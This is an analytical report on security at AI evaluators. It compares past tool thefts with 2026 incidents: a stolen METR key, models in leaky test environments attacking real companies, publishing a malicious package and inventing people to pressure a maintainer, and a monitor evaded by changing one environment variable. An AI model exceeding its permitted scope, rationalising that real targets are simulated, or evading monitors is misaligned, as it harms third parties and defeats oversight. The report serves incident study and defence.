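If FireEye had kept quiet about the theft, there would probably have been some stealthier break-ins, but nothing on the scale of WannaCry. The stolen tools relied largely on familiar techniques, many of them already public, and targeted flaws that already had fixes. FireEye itself didn't think the theft would greatly advance the attackers' abilities. The signatures it released made using the tools riskier, but a capable spy agency had little need for them.

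If the NSA had acted as FireEye did and told Microsoft about EternalBlue when the Shadow Brokers first appeared in August 2016, Microsoft might have released its fix six months earlier, and more computers would have had it by the following May. The benefit might still have been limited. The fix was already 59 days old when WannaCry struck and 105 days old when NotPetya struck. Every NHS organisation infected by WannaCry was running unpatched or unsupported versions of Windows, and some of them would presumably have ignored an earlier fix as well.

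So most of the difference seems to come from what the stolen collections contained. EternalBlue worked on an enormous number of computers and let a program spread without human help. FireEye's collection had nothing comparable.

What the tools contained also affected how each organisation could respond. FireEye could safely publish its countermeasures on the first day because its tools exploited flaws that were already public. A detailed signature for a zero-day can help attackers work out the flaw before a fix exists. The NSA also had more to lose from disclosure than FireEye, whose red team could replace its tools fairly easily. Telling Microsoft meant giving up a tool that the NSA had reportedly used for years.

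The two thefts are also hard to compare because the thieves acted differently afterward. As far as anyone knows, FireEye's thieves kept the tools private, while the Shadow Brokers published theirs. If a spy agency had taken EternalBlue and used it quietly, the public might never have heard of it, and the NSA's loss might look as harmless as FireEye's. Two cases can't show how much weight each factor deserves, but they give an evaluator reason to doubt that a fast, honest announcement will make up for losing something very dangerous.

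### Lessons for people who store such material

The CIA case is the best argument for dividing material up. The CIA reviewers concluded with moderate confidence that WikiLeaks never got the Gold folder, which held the newest and most usable tools. They reasoned that the folder was better protected, that WikiLeaks had published older versions of tools in it, and that its several terabytes made it hard to copy. An AI evaluator could imitate the protection, but its most dangerous files may be a few pages of text, which are easy to copy. The review also supports deleting old material, because Schulte could reach years of work that he had no current need for.

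Mozilla's experience supports limiting the value of whatever material a team keeps. When an intruder opened 53 reports of severe flaws, Mozilla had already fixed 43 of them. A red team can make its own files less useful to a thief by reporting jailbreaks promptly, provided the developer fixes the weakness.

Victims with good logs could respond much better. Mozilla could review a list of 185 reports, identify the ten that mattered, and check that it had fixed each one. The CIA didn't know what it had lost, so it had to plan for almost anything. Its network also met all of the agency's security requirements at the time, so passing an audit would not have helped.

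The Schulte and Williams cases show that an organisation has to watch even the people it trusts, and that noticing a warning sign isn't enough. Schulte's managers caught him giving himself privileges he wasn't allowed to have and revoked them two weeks or less before the theft, but nobody closed the session he had left open. Williams was well paid and had made a career in intelligence, but neither kept him from stealing. Trenchant knew it had a leak and put Williams, who was responsible for it, in charge of the investigation. An evaluator should give that job to somebody who never had access to the missing files, which in a small organisation will usually mean an outsider. Doing so at Trenchant would also have been fairer to the employee who lost his job.

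Uren draws a more modest conclusion about Trenchant. As a defence contractor, L3Harris presumably had strict security already. He expects governments to ask such firms for closer checks on staff, but accepts that some secrets will leak anyway. The two views are compatible, because closer checks may catch a thief like Williams sooner, but an organisation still needs a plan in case they fail.

The FireEye and CIA thefts both support preparing countermeasures in advance. FireEye had hundreds ready when it announced its loss, while the CIA had none. Larkfield could prepare by writing a single page for each kind of material it stores. For a key, the page would give the name and telephone number of the person at the developer who can cancel it at night. For a jailbreak, it would list every model on which the attack has worked. Larkfield could then tell the developer in the first hour which filters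 to change, without first searching through old transcripts.

These lessons come only from discovered thefts. The five cases are known through public announcements and criminal trials, and a careful spy's theft would lead to neither. The CIA's reviewers admitted that if Schulte had given the files to a foreign state instead of WikiLeaks, the agency might still not have known about the theft. The typical theft may therefore go on for longer than these did, and its harm may be harder to notice.

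### Where the analogy with AI material breaks down

A software maker can fix the flaw that a stolen exploit uses, and defenders can often recognise the exploit by its signature. Neither remedy exists for some of the material that AI red teams hold.

| Stolen item | Can anyone disable it? | Can anyone detect its use? |
|---|---|---|
| Access key | Yes, within minutes | Yes, from the developer's records |
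| Zero-day | Yes, once the maker writes a fix and users install it | Often, once defenders understand the flaw |
| Jailbreak for a model on the developer's servers | Partly | Partly |
| Jailbreak for a downloaded model | No | No |
| Answer containing a malicious program | Partly, by fixing the flaws it exploits | Often, by signature |
| Answer containing laboratory advice | No | Rarely |

A stolen access key is easier to deal with than any of the conventional tools. The developer can cancel it in one place, without anyone else having to install a patch, and can check what the thief asked the model if it keeps records. But cancelling the key doesn't take back the answers the thief already has. METR's thief had three weeks before anyone stopped him, and an afternoon with a helpful-only model might be enough to get dangerous answers.

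The comparison is exact for zero-days, because an exploit for Windows works the same way whether an AI model or a human expert wrote it. EternalBlue and Coruna both show that a fix protects only the people who install it. Coordinated disclosure can start the repair before any theft occurs, but the NSA chose not to disclose the flaw behind EternalBlue while it was still using the exploit.

If a model runs on the developer's own servers, one change protects every user from a stolen jailbreak at once, an advantage Microsoft didn't have in 2017. The difficulty is deciding what to change. The Mozilla engineer distinguishes between an easy fix, which repairs the one place where a flaw was found, and the right fix, which removes the whole family of flaws. Blocking the exact wording of a stolen jailbreak is an easy fix, and a thief can get round it by rewording the prompt. Training the model or its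 filters to resist that style of attack would be closer to what Mozilla did, but developers have no reliable way to confirm that they have caught every variation.

Signatures for jailbreaks are also harder to publish safely. FireEye could publish a rule that recognised a program without publishing the program. A jailbreak may be only a paragraph long, so a rule precise enough to catch it could reveal much of its wording. A hash would hide the wording but miss any copy with one letter changed. Developers can instead share the prompt privately and search their records for similar requests, which may reveal whether anyone has used it. None of this helps once people have downloaded the model, because the developer can't see what they ask it.

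If a stolen hazardous answer is a malicious program, defenders can respond much as they did to the theft of FireEye's tools, by writing signatures to detect it and closing the flaws it relies on. These defenses don't work against sound advice on growing a pathogen, because the advice relies on biology, which no manufacturer can update, and a thief can follow it without using a network that defenders could monitor.

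There are partial substitutes. Many companies that make DNA to order check requests against lists of dangerous sequences, which is a little like checking files against malware signatures. An evaluator that lost a file of laboratory advice could privately tell a government which materials or services the advice depends on, so that suppliers could watch for unusual orders. This would work only if the thief had to buy something distinctive, and it would reveal the dangerous details to more people. Governments can also stockpile treatments for some diseases, but developing a new one would take far longer than a weekend.

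Laboratory advice also doesn't lose its value over time the way hacking tools do. Most of the severe flaws in Mozilla's stolen reports had lost their value before the intruder read them, and old phone exploits gradually become useless as people replace their phones.

In another respect, the analogy makes AI material look more dangerous than it is. EternalBlue let one program infect computers around the world within hours, and the people whose machines spread it needed no skill. Laboratory advice can cause harm only if a capable person acts on it, so a leaked file of biology answers would probably cause no visible harm in its first week, or its first year. The danger would be the small chance that someone able and willing to misuse the file found it, and the evaluator that lost it could do little to reduce that chance over time.

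## Security failures at AI evaluators and their suppliers

Thieves and disloyal staff caused the losses at FireEye, the CIA and the others. AI evaluators and their suppliers had similar intrusions in 2026, but they also had failures that those older organisations never had to plan for, in which a model under test went beyond the exercise and acted on strangers' computers. While an intrusion endangers the evaluator's secrets, a test that reaches real systems endangers other people and can leave the evaluator holding their passwords and data.

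### A key on a researcher's own server

The theft at METR in March 2026 began on a researcher's personal server, which METR didn't run. The researcher rented the server from Amazon and used it to run AI agents, which are models that work through tasks by themselves. The server held a key to METR's account for public models, and the researcher had deliberately put the server on the public internet behind a Google login. The app that controlled the agents was largely written by AI and had a "fail-open" flaw, which meant that when the login check stopped working, the app let everyone in. The server stayed open for several days.

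According to METR, the attacker stole the key by asking one of the agents for it, then added a login to the server to get back in later.

Over the next three weeks the thief used an average of nearly $29,000 of credits a day. METR gives three reasons why its staff didn't notice. First, they were used to very heavy model use during large evaluations and to a stream of odd errors, many of them meaningless, when testing unreleased models. Second, the internal dashboard didn't show every user when the developer was rejecting requests for exceeding the account's limits. Third, the developer had given METR the credits for free, so METR had no bill to query and couldn't set a spending limit on the key. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* notes that the $600,000 is the credits' commercial value, not money that METR lost.

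At that average rate, an alert set at $5,000 a day would have gone off after a little over four hours. It might also have gone off during METR's own large evaluations, and people soon ignore alerts that are usually false alarms.

Once METR realised that the extra traffic did not come from any evaluation, it traced the traffic to the server and cut off all the researcher's access. It copied the server's disk for examination, replaced every credential on it, and copied and wiped the researcher's laptop. It also told the AI company that had supplied the credits. Calif, METR's security consultant, checked the findings and searched independently for further damage. The investigation found that the thief had taken a single key.

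METR then tightened its rules for both employees and contractors on putting its credentials or data on outside machines. Researchers now go through a security review before putting an app on the public internet. METR has also added spending alerts to its keys where it can and tried to remove alerts that were only noise.

METR had decided beforehand not to give the researcher access to unreleased models, hidden reasoning or models without safeguards. The server therefore held no key to any of them, which kept the theft from being much worse.

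### A database with the wrong records in it

The hackers who probed METR's systems in May came closer to something sensitive. After someone tipped it off that it was a target, METR turned off nearly all its public services. It also suspended its staff's access to sensitive data while it worked out how far the attack had gone.

Around the same time, METR made two mistakes that together gave outsiders a way to reach data from sensitive models. Its public transcript viewer exposed a way to send queries to a database. The queries were read-only and by default returned only public records, but a bug allowed access to unpublished results too. The database was supposed to hold only results from public models, but some data from sensitive models had been added by accident. Without that data, the bug would have exposed only unpublished results about publicly available models.

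METR took the query service down during the general shutdown but put it back up a few days later without noticing the bug. An independent researcher found and reported the bug.

METR believes that the hackers got nothing. They had tried the query service only in passing before the shutdown, and didn't try it again when it came back. To reach the sensitive transcripts, they would have had to find the bug, exploit it, work out which records mattered and download those, all without causing an error message. METR calls this highly unlikely, and it probably is. But its argument is weaker than Mozilla's, because Mozilla could list each bug report its intruder had opened. METR has extended its logging of database queries since the attack, which suggests that its earlier logs were less detailed than it would have liked.

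METR now runs its public applications in an environment separate from its internal systems, so that a mistake in a public service can't expose internal data. It has also shut down systems it no longer needed, made its credentials expire sooner, and had Calif attack its systems again.

METR had earned a SOC 2 Type I certificate, for which an auditor examines the design of an organisation's security controls at one point in time. Such an audit is useful to clients but would be unlikely to reveal a researcher's private server or a few records in the wrong database.

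METR published its account of both incidents on 31 August, more than five months after the key was stolen. It had shown the draft to several of the AI companies it works with and made some minor wording changes at their request.

### Unauthorised users of Claude Mythos Preview

On 21 April 2026 Bloomberg reported that a few people from a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had withheld from the public because of its hacking abilities. Most of the story comes from a person familiar with the group, and Anthropic confirmed very little of it.

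Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through the environment of one of its vendors. The Next Web reports that the company had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or extended beyond that vendor.

Bloomberg's source claimed much more. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the source said the group gained access on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced the limited release, and had used the model regularly since then, though not for cybersecurity purposes. The source supported this with screenshots and a live demonstration. The demonstration is good evidence that the group had access on the day of the demonstration, but it can't establish what the group had done with the model in the preceding two weeks.

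Fortune (2026) summarises Bloomberg's report on how the group gained access. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, which gave the group a way in. The group then guessed the model's location from knowledge of Anthropic's past practices. Other hackers had obtained that knowledge from Mercor, a startup that supplies AI companies with training data. The group reportedly still had access when Bloomberg published.

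If this is right, two suppliers contributed to the failure, which didn't require either of them to leak the model itself. The information leaked from Mercor was an indicator in the operational-security sense, because the group could use Anthropic's habits in arranging its systems to work out where to look. Anthropic can cancel a contractor's login in minutes, but outsiders will still know how it organises its systems, so it would also have to change the pattern. It could do this easily by giving test systems random names and addresses.

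The case also shows why it's hard to limit a release to trusted companies. Each company brings its own staff and contractors, whom the developer has usually never met.

### A sealed test that was open to the internet

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Two days later Anthropic began searching its own test records for anything similar.

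Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes what the search found. Irregular, which runs some of Anthropic's cyber tests, had built a set of capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must break into a machine on a practice network and find a hidden piece of text, the "flag". Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet. Neither company knew this until the review, and Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between them.

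Three models attacked real organisations as a result. All three were running without Anthropic's usual filters and monitoring.

- Claude Opus 4.7 had a fictional target that shared its name with a real company's web address. In four runs it attacked the real company, taking credentials and gaining access to a database with several hundred rows of live data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in the public library from which most Python programmers install code. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its systems.
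- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

Anthropic halted all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day the first suspicious transcripts turned up, and had identified all three incidents by the next day. It told Irregular and tried to notify the three organisations on 27 July. The two it reached had noticed nothing. The earliest incident dated from April, about three months earlier.

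The runs lasted between roughly 10 and 34 hours each, long enough for someone watching to intervene, so the speed of the attacks does little to explain the delay. Anthropic watched some high-risk evaluations live, but it generally only had software review a sample of the transcripts afterwards. The 30 July incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed. A random 1% sample would have had about a 6% chance (1 − 0.99⁶) of including any of them.

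Anthropic had used an AI agent to search the transcripts, but the agent overlooked a set from runs that also turned out to have internet access. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR to review, Anthropic found a fourth incident in that set. It dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, so it had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan passed 9.2 million of them to Claude for a closer look. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

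These tests also unintentionally produced dangerous transcripts. A transcript of an attack on a real company presumably contains whatever the model took, including passwords that may still work. Anthropic published a redacted transcript of the Mythos 5 run but withheld the others to protect the affected organisations. METR is to have wide access to the transcripts for its independent investigation, under an agreement that initially runs for eight weeks. A developer and an independent evaluator could therefore both hold copies of data that a model took from a company that has never dealt with either.

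### A second explanation six weeks later

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. The models had been told something false about their environment, so they reasonably mistook real systems for parts of the exercise.

By 9 September Anthropic had changed its mind. It now thought the models had been biased towards reading the evidence in whatever way let them continue, and reckless about the harm they might do. It also said it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed from what they had written.

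The change came partly from an experiment. Researchers edited Mythos 5's transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, then reran the model from points partway through. The model acknowledged possible harm more often, but its behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the exercise, it took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about these percentages because the models correctly said that they were in a simulation.

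The two explanations call for different precautions. If the false statement was the whole problem, a truthful prompt and a properly sealed network would solve it. If a model also tends to explain away signs that a target is real, the evaluator can't rely on it to stop when the set-up is wrong.

The same tendency can mislead monitoring software. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning after a run, and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it treated the model's claim that the systems were simulated as true. Monitors that block actions during the run caught this behaviour reliably. A record of which computers a model contacted would be harder to dispute than the model's own account.

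### An internet connection left open on purpose

The British government's case became public on 4 August. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had deliberately given its test agents internet access, partly so that they could download tools. It had also arranged for the developers' cyber filters to be switched off to measure the models' full capabilities.

AISI used seven models in 122 runs to compare two practice networks. In ten of those runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 actions that the exercise didn't call for, all against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to put pressure on the project's maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence that any of the actions had led to real harm,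 but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

Both GPT-5.6 Sol actions came from a single run. Nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs (about 21%) included at least one unsanctioned action, compared with one of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol and none of 44 for the other five models. The percentage is a poor guide to other tests, because most of the actions came from one sustained effort by one agent. Some runs also weren't independent, because one agent left public messages explaining how to reuse the accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them.

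AISI had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier, weaker models and, by its own account, didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough. It also hadn't instructed the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it didn't think models with safety training needed the instruction. In a number of runs, a mistake in the prompt made the exercise look impossible to solve within its bounds. But agents also misbehaved in some correctly configured runs, so the mistake doesn't explain all of the misbehaviour.

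AISI discovered the problem much sooner than Anthropic had, but still three days after the behaviour began. On the morning of 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. General security monitoring had picked this up, as there was no monitoring of the evaluation itself. Within about an hour, the team had ended every run, isolated the machines and disabled internal access to the most capable models.

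Before publishing, AISI told GitHub, which hosted the project, and worked with it to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users the agents had contacted. AISI also notified others affected and plans an outside review by METR. In statements carried by CNN (2026), Anthropic stressed that the conditions were permissive and set no specific limits on internet use, while OpenAI said it would work with the industry on safer high-risk testing.

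AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each test. It is adding finer network controls, monitoring that can block an action as it happens, and checks that every task can be solved by the intended route. It is also searching its past evaluations for similar behaviour.

### New terms for outside testers

Anthropic began strengthening its defences across the company in April, before the summer's incidents came to light, and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that this effort missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". It calls the incidents a failure of operational security as well as of alignment.

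The company paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models, and resumed them after setting out practices for every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards:

1. Seal the environment. By default it has no internet access, and its only outside connection is to the model. Access keys stay outside it, and the evaluator checks all this before every evaluation.
2. Test the seal. Under close human supervision and with no internet connection, the model looks for ways out. It has instructions to stop and report if it finds one.
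3. Confirm that the exercise has a solution, because agents facing an impossible task tend to look for one elsewhere.
4. State the scope in the prompt, including the permitted targets and actions.
5. Watch the run as it happens, including the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If the model goes out of bounds, the monitor ends the run and alerts a person.

Anthropic wants evaluators to phrase the limits in the fourth step as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", which still applies if somebody has misconfigured the network. In that case, the statement "You do not have internet access" would be false and would give the model a reason to treat whatever it reaches as part of the exercise.

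Larkfield could follow most of these practices with little effort. Writing a clear scope takes minutes, and one engineer could check the network before each test. Monitoring would be harder. A 34-hour run lasts through at least one night, so Larkfield would need software that can stop the run automatically and someone on call overnight.

Sealed tests may also underestimate a model's capabilities, because real attackers use the internet and the model can't. Anthropic allows tests that need an internet connection if it and the evaluator can work out a reliable way to detect and stop a model that goes outside its scope.

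### Incidents outside hacking tests

The problem also occurred outside exercises that told a model to attack something. On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described more cases, some of them on websites run by US federal, state and local agencies. Claude had run commands on somebody else's server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that should have required a token or payment, and exceeded the limits on its web-reading tool. Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the summer's and their effects minimal.

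The New York Times reported that Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a form on the State Department's website, and that the department processed none of them (quoted in Willison, 2026).

Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency. It didn't name the organisations publicly, partly at their request and partly because doing so could point attackers to an unfixed weakness. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. According to *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (IANS, 2026), the disclosure prompted the White House to direct AI companies to secure their systems.

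That month Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, published its own report, *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*. It covers three events in October involving Trajectory Labs, a public benefit corporation. Agents in an outside evaluation probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated members of its staff, but accessed no private data.

The agents were taking part in an alignment evaluation, which tests how a model behaves, not how well it can hack. An evaluator that seals its network only for cyber tests would leave it open during a test like this one. Anthropic has said it plans to extend its practices beyond evaluations, and Epoch AI's experience is a reason to cover every kind of evaluation first. The risk depends on whether the model can act on the outside world during the test, whatever the test measures.

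### Comparing the causes

| Failure | What the organisation got wrong | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| METR's stolen key | A work key on a personal server, with no spending limit | METR noticed unexplained use after three weeks |
| METR's exposed database | A bug in a public service, and sensitive records stored in the wrong place | An independent researcher reported it |
| Mythos Preview | Access through a vendor, reportedly helped by an earlier leak at Mercor | Bloomberg reported it two weeks after the group got in |
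| Tests built by Irregular | Two companies misunderstood whether a network was sealed | Anthropic searched its records after OpenAI's disclosure, up to seven months later |
| AISI's practice networks | An outdated decision to allow internet access, and no live monitoring | AISI's security team noticed odd traffic after three days |

Several of these mistakes happened where one party's responsibility ended and another's began. METR's security staff didn't manage the researcher's server, and Anthropic didn't manage its vendor's environment. Irregular built the exercises and Anthropic wrote the instructions, so neither company had all the information needed to see that the exercises and instructions conflicted. An evaluator can reduce this risk by naming one person to check the connection directly before a test, even if a contract specifies or a colleague reports that it is closed.

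Evaluators also find it harder than most companies to recognise a security breach. Suppose that an alert for heavy daily use goes off on 90% of the days a thief has a stolen key. If an ordinary company's normal use sets off the alert on 1% of days, an alert raises the odds of theft 90-fold. If an evaluator's normal use sets it off on 45% of days, an alert only doubles them. These figures are invented, but they fit METR's explanation of why nobody reacted to three weeks of heavy use. Hacking tests pose the same problem, because their transcripts are supposed to contain attacks.

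A better alarm would compare activity with what was planned. METR recognised the theft once it realised that no evaluation accounted for the traffic. It could have made that comparison on the first day if researchers had logged each large run in advance. In a hacking exercise, the plan is the list of permitted targets, and any connection to a computer not on the list deserves attention.

The protections that worked against intruders would have done less to stop models from causing damage during tests. METR lost only a key to public models because it had limited what the researcher could reach. Such limits protect secrets, but the models in the Irregular and AISI tests needed no secrets from the evaluator to do damage. Anthropic's test machines were not connected to its sensitive internal systems, which protected Anthropic but not the companies that the models attacked. A sealed network would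 probably have prevented the Irregular incidents, but it wouldn't stop a contractor from sharing a login.

The delays were not mainly due to skilful concealment either. Anthropic's transcripts of the January incident existed for about seven months before anybody recognised what was in them, and the company started looking because of OpenAI's disclosure. The Wikimedia Foundation also searched its own sites and confirmed unauthorised edits by OpenAI's agents, according to a statement quoted by Willison. Publishing a failure therefore helps other organisations know what to search for. METR ran an initial scan of its own evaluations and found no evidence that agents had hacked anyone, but evaluators that have never searched their transcripts have no basis for saying the same.

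## Privileged model access, and where outsiders should use it

METR lost little beyond computing time when its key was stolen, because the key worked only on models that any customer could use. Much of an evaluator's work requires privileged access, meaning access to a model or its developer's systems beyond what an ordinary customer gets. What a thief could do with it depends on how much access the developer has granted and where the testers use it.

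### From ordinary queries to internal documents

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access to models into three types. With black-box access, testers can question a model and read its answers, sometimes along with its hidden chain of thought. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals. White-box access gives testers a full view of the internals and lets them train the model further.

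The main kinds of access allow quite different tests and would be useful to different thieves:

| Access | What testers can do | What a thief would gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary queries | Look for jailbreaks in the product as customers use it | Free use of the model |
| Helpful-only model, or filters switched off | Measure how much the model could help someone who got past its safeguards | Hazardous answers on demand, without a jailbreak |
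| Hidden chain of thought | Distinguish a model that can't do a task from one that is refusing or holding back | Material for training a rival model |
| Log-probabilities and activations | Estimate how often rare behaviour occurs and look for knowledge the model doesn't reveal | Clues to the model's size and design |
| Fine-tuning | Find out how easily further training removes the safeguards | A way to make a private helpful-only model |
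| Weights | Run all of these tests without the developer's help | The model itself, permanently |
| Internal documents | Check the developer's claims and look for gaps in its own tests | Trade secrets and a description of the defences |

Log-probabilities record how likely the model was to choose each possible next word. Suppose a model gives a dangerous three-word reply once in 10,000 tries. A tester who can only read answers and asks 1,000 times has a 90% chance (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰) of never seeing it. With log-probabilities, the tester can look up the probability of each word of that reply in turn. If the figures are 10%, 5% and 2%, the chance of the whole reply is 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.02, or one in 10,000. This works only if the tester already knows which reply to look for.

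The same numbers reveal something about the model's design. A model that chooses among 100,000 possible next words calculates all their scores from a much shorter list of internal values. Someone who collects enough sets of scores can work out the length of that list, which developers often keep secret.

The terms black-box, grey-box and white-box describe how far testers can see into a model, and they are a poor guide to what a thief could do. Access to a helpful-only model counts as black-box because testers see only its answers. But a terrorist would get far more from a key to that model than from a folder of activations (the numbers a model computes as it runs), which only a researcher could use. An evaluator deciding what to protect first should therefore use the last column of the table.

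Charnock and colleagues treat information and time as separate parts of access. Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the longest assessments run for more than 20 working days. Testers with more time can repeat runs and fix faults in their own tests, but their credentials also stay active for longer, which adds risk. Setting accounts to expire on an agreed date is an easy way to limit that risk.

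The same paper combines the three parts into levels. AL1, with black-box access and minimal information, might suit a minor update. AL2, with grey-box access and substantial information, might suit a model that is significantly more capable than the last. AL3, with white-box access and comprehensive information, might suit a step-change in capability, or a release that depends on the result. Under this scheme, outsiders get the deepest access to the models most worth stealing, so where they work matters a great deal.

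### Remote, hosted and embedded testing

Suppose Larkfield's biologist has to ask a client's helpful-only model 500 questions and grade the answers. She could do this in three ways.

She would usually work remotely, with the key, the answers and her notes all on systems that Larkfield owns or rents. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has supported this kind of work, in which outside teams apply their own methods to early versions of a model. Remote access can go as far as internal models' raw chains of thought, which the four participating developers gave METR for its *Frontier Risk Report*.

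In a hosted arrangement, the developer sets up a closed workspace on its own servers. The biologist logs in from Larkfield's office and grades answers on screen but can't download them, and the key to the model never leaves the workspace. Someone checks her results before they go out. Researchers who study confidential health records often work this way. The developer can also let her start a fine-tuning run, or look at some of the model's internal numbers, without giving her the weights.

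Hosting protects the developer's secrets better than the evaluator's. Larkfield's private test questions would be on a client's servers, where the client might read or train on them. A secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read, could in principle test a secret model with secret questions. But Charnock and colleagues note that enclaves require every party to be online at once, and that such privacy tools must become more efficient before anyone can rely on them for large computations.

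In an embedded assessment, the biologist works within the developer's organization, usually in its offices and on its equipment. She can ask engineers what a log entry means, go to meetings, and request another file when an answer puzzles her.

| | Remote | Hosted | Embedded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | Evaluator's database, usually with a copy at the developer | Developer's servers | Developer's servers |
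| Notes | Evaluator's laptops and shared folders | Inside the workspace, plus anything the tester writes down elsewhere | Company laptop, plus whatever the developer lets out |
| Credentials | Model key on the evaluator's server | Login on the evaluator's side; model key inside | Company account and device |
| Who can read the file | Evaluator's staff, perhaps its cloud host, and the developer if it keeps logs | Approved testers and the developer's administrators | Approved testers and the developer's administrators |

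Keeping everything in one place can greatly reduce the risk of theft. In the earlier invented example, a developer, an evaluator and a contractor each had a copy of a file, and the chance of at least one leak in a year was about 25%. With only the developer's copy, it would be 2%. The real improvement would be smaller, because a tester can still photograph a screen or remember a paragraph, and a thief can still steal a login to the hosted workspace.

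### GovAI's argument for working on site

In September 2026, researchers at GovAI, which studies the governance of AI, and several other institutions argued that on-site work lets developers give outsiders deeper access with better security. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, reason roughly as follows:

1. Some serious risks depend on how a developer uses its models internally, such as what its AI agents may do and who monitors them.
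2. Outsiders can't assess those risks properly without access to the live systems. A copy made for them may be wrong, and it soon goes out of date.
3. Remote access often exposes credentials over the internet, so an evaluator's weak security endangers the developer.
4. On site, the developer can require company devices, escorts and locked review rooms.

They conclude that a developer can safely show an evaluator more in its own building than it could over the internet.

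The best evidence for the first two steps comes from a pilot in March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. They found that changing a single environment variable made the system misclassify an agent's traffic, so Anthropic's monitors were much less likely to examine it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anybody without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face incident arose well before the models involved were finished, so a test of the final version could not have caught it.

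A second case is less encouraging. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating that incident. Being on site helped them ask better questions. They could ask how OpenAI had put together the data, and they requested a fuller set of transcripts. But OpenAI still decided what they could see, and they couldn't question the model involved or get direct access to the relevant infrastructure data. There was also so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

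For the third step, Charnock and colleagues note that stolen credentials are among the most common ways into an organisation, and that leaked keys can stay valid for months. For the fourth, they cite practices from older industries. A bank under inspection by the European Central Bank must give the inspectors a lockable room and read-only access to its systems. Visitors to some secure American government facilities hand over their phones and other devices.

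The argument combines two benefits: using the developer's equipment and being near its staff. Hosted workspaces provide much of the first without travel. The GovAI paper accepts that embedded evaluators could work remotely, as many employees do, but expects on-site work to give them more context and stronger controls. How much the context matters depends on the test. Larkfield's biologist needs a model and a list of questions, so a hosted workspace would probably be enough for her. METR's employee had to understand how Anthropic's systems fitted together, which would have been much harder from outside.

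### Objections to embedding

Embedded evaluators see and hear more than they need for their work. They overhear conversations and see other people's screens, and employees may informally tell them things they have never raised with their own managers. This is useful for oversight but makes it hard for the developer to control what outsiders learn.

Charnock and colleagues suggest giving evaluators only the permissions their task requires, logging what they open, and seating them away from unrelated work. They also recommend cooling-off periods, during which a former evaluator may not work for a competitor. Some senior American bank examiners, for instance, must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they have supervised. With strict enough rules, an embedded evaluator might be less likely to carry secrets to a rival than an employee who can change jobs freely.

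That comparison is fair for staff who leave the evaluator, but it doesn't cover those who stay. METR has assessments at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and a rule about future employment doesn't separate an evaluator's work for one current client from its work for another.

Another objection is that the developer could monitor the evaluator's notes. If the biologist drafts her criticisms on the developer's laptop, its administrators may be able to read them before she has finished, and logs will show which files made her suspicious. The company could use that warning to prepare its defence or narrow her access.

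The two sides can agree in advance on who may read the evaluator's files and for what reasons, such as a suspected theft. They can also deposit notes with a third party. The GovAI paper proposes this as a way to control what leaves the building, but it would also protect the evaluator, because a sealed copy would show whether anybody had later changed the original. A simpler precaution is for the evaluator to take home a hash of each day's notes, which would expose any alteration.

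Keeping the notes at Larkfield would carry its own risks, because thieves might steal them or a court might demand them. A federal court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a breach. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators promise to tell the developer of any such demand, where the law allows it, and ask the court to keep sensitive parts confidential.

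Independence is harder to secure. In September, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argued that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argued that the conflict-of-interest rules for accountants would probably require METR to withdraw.

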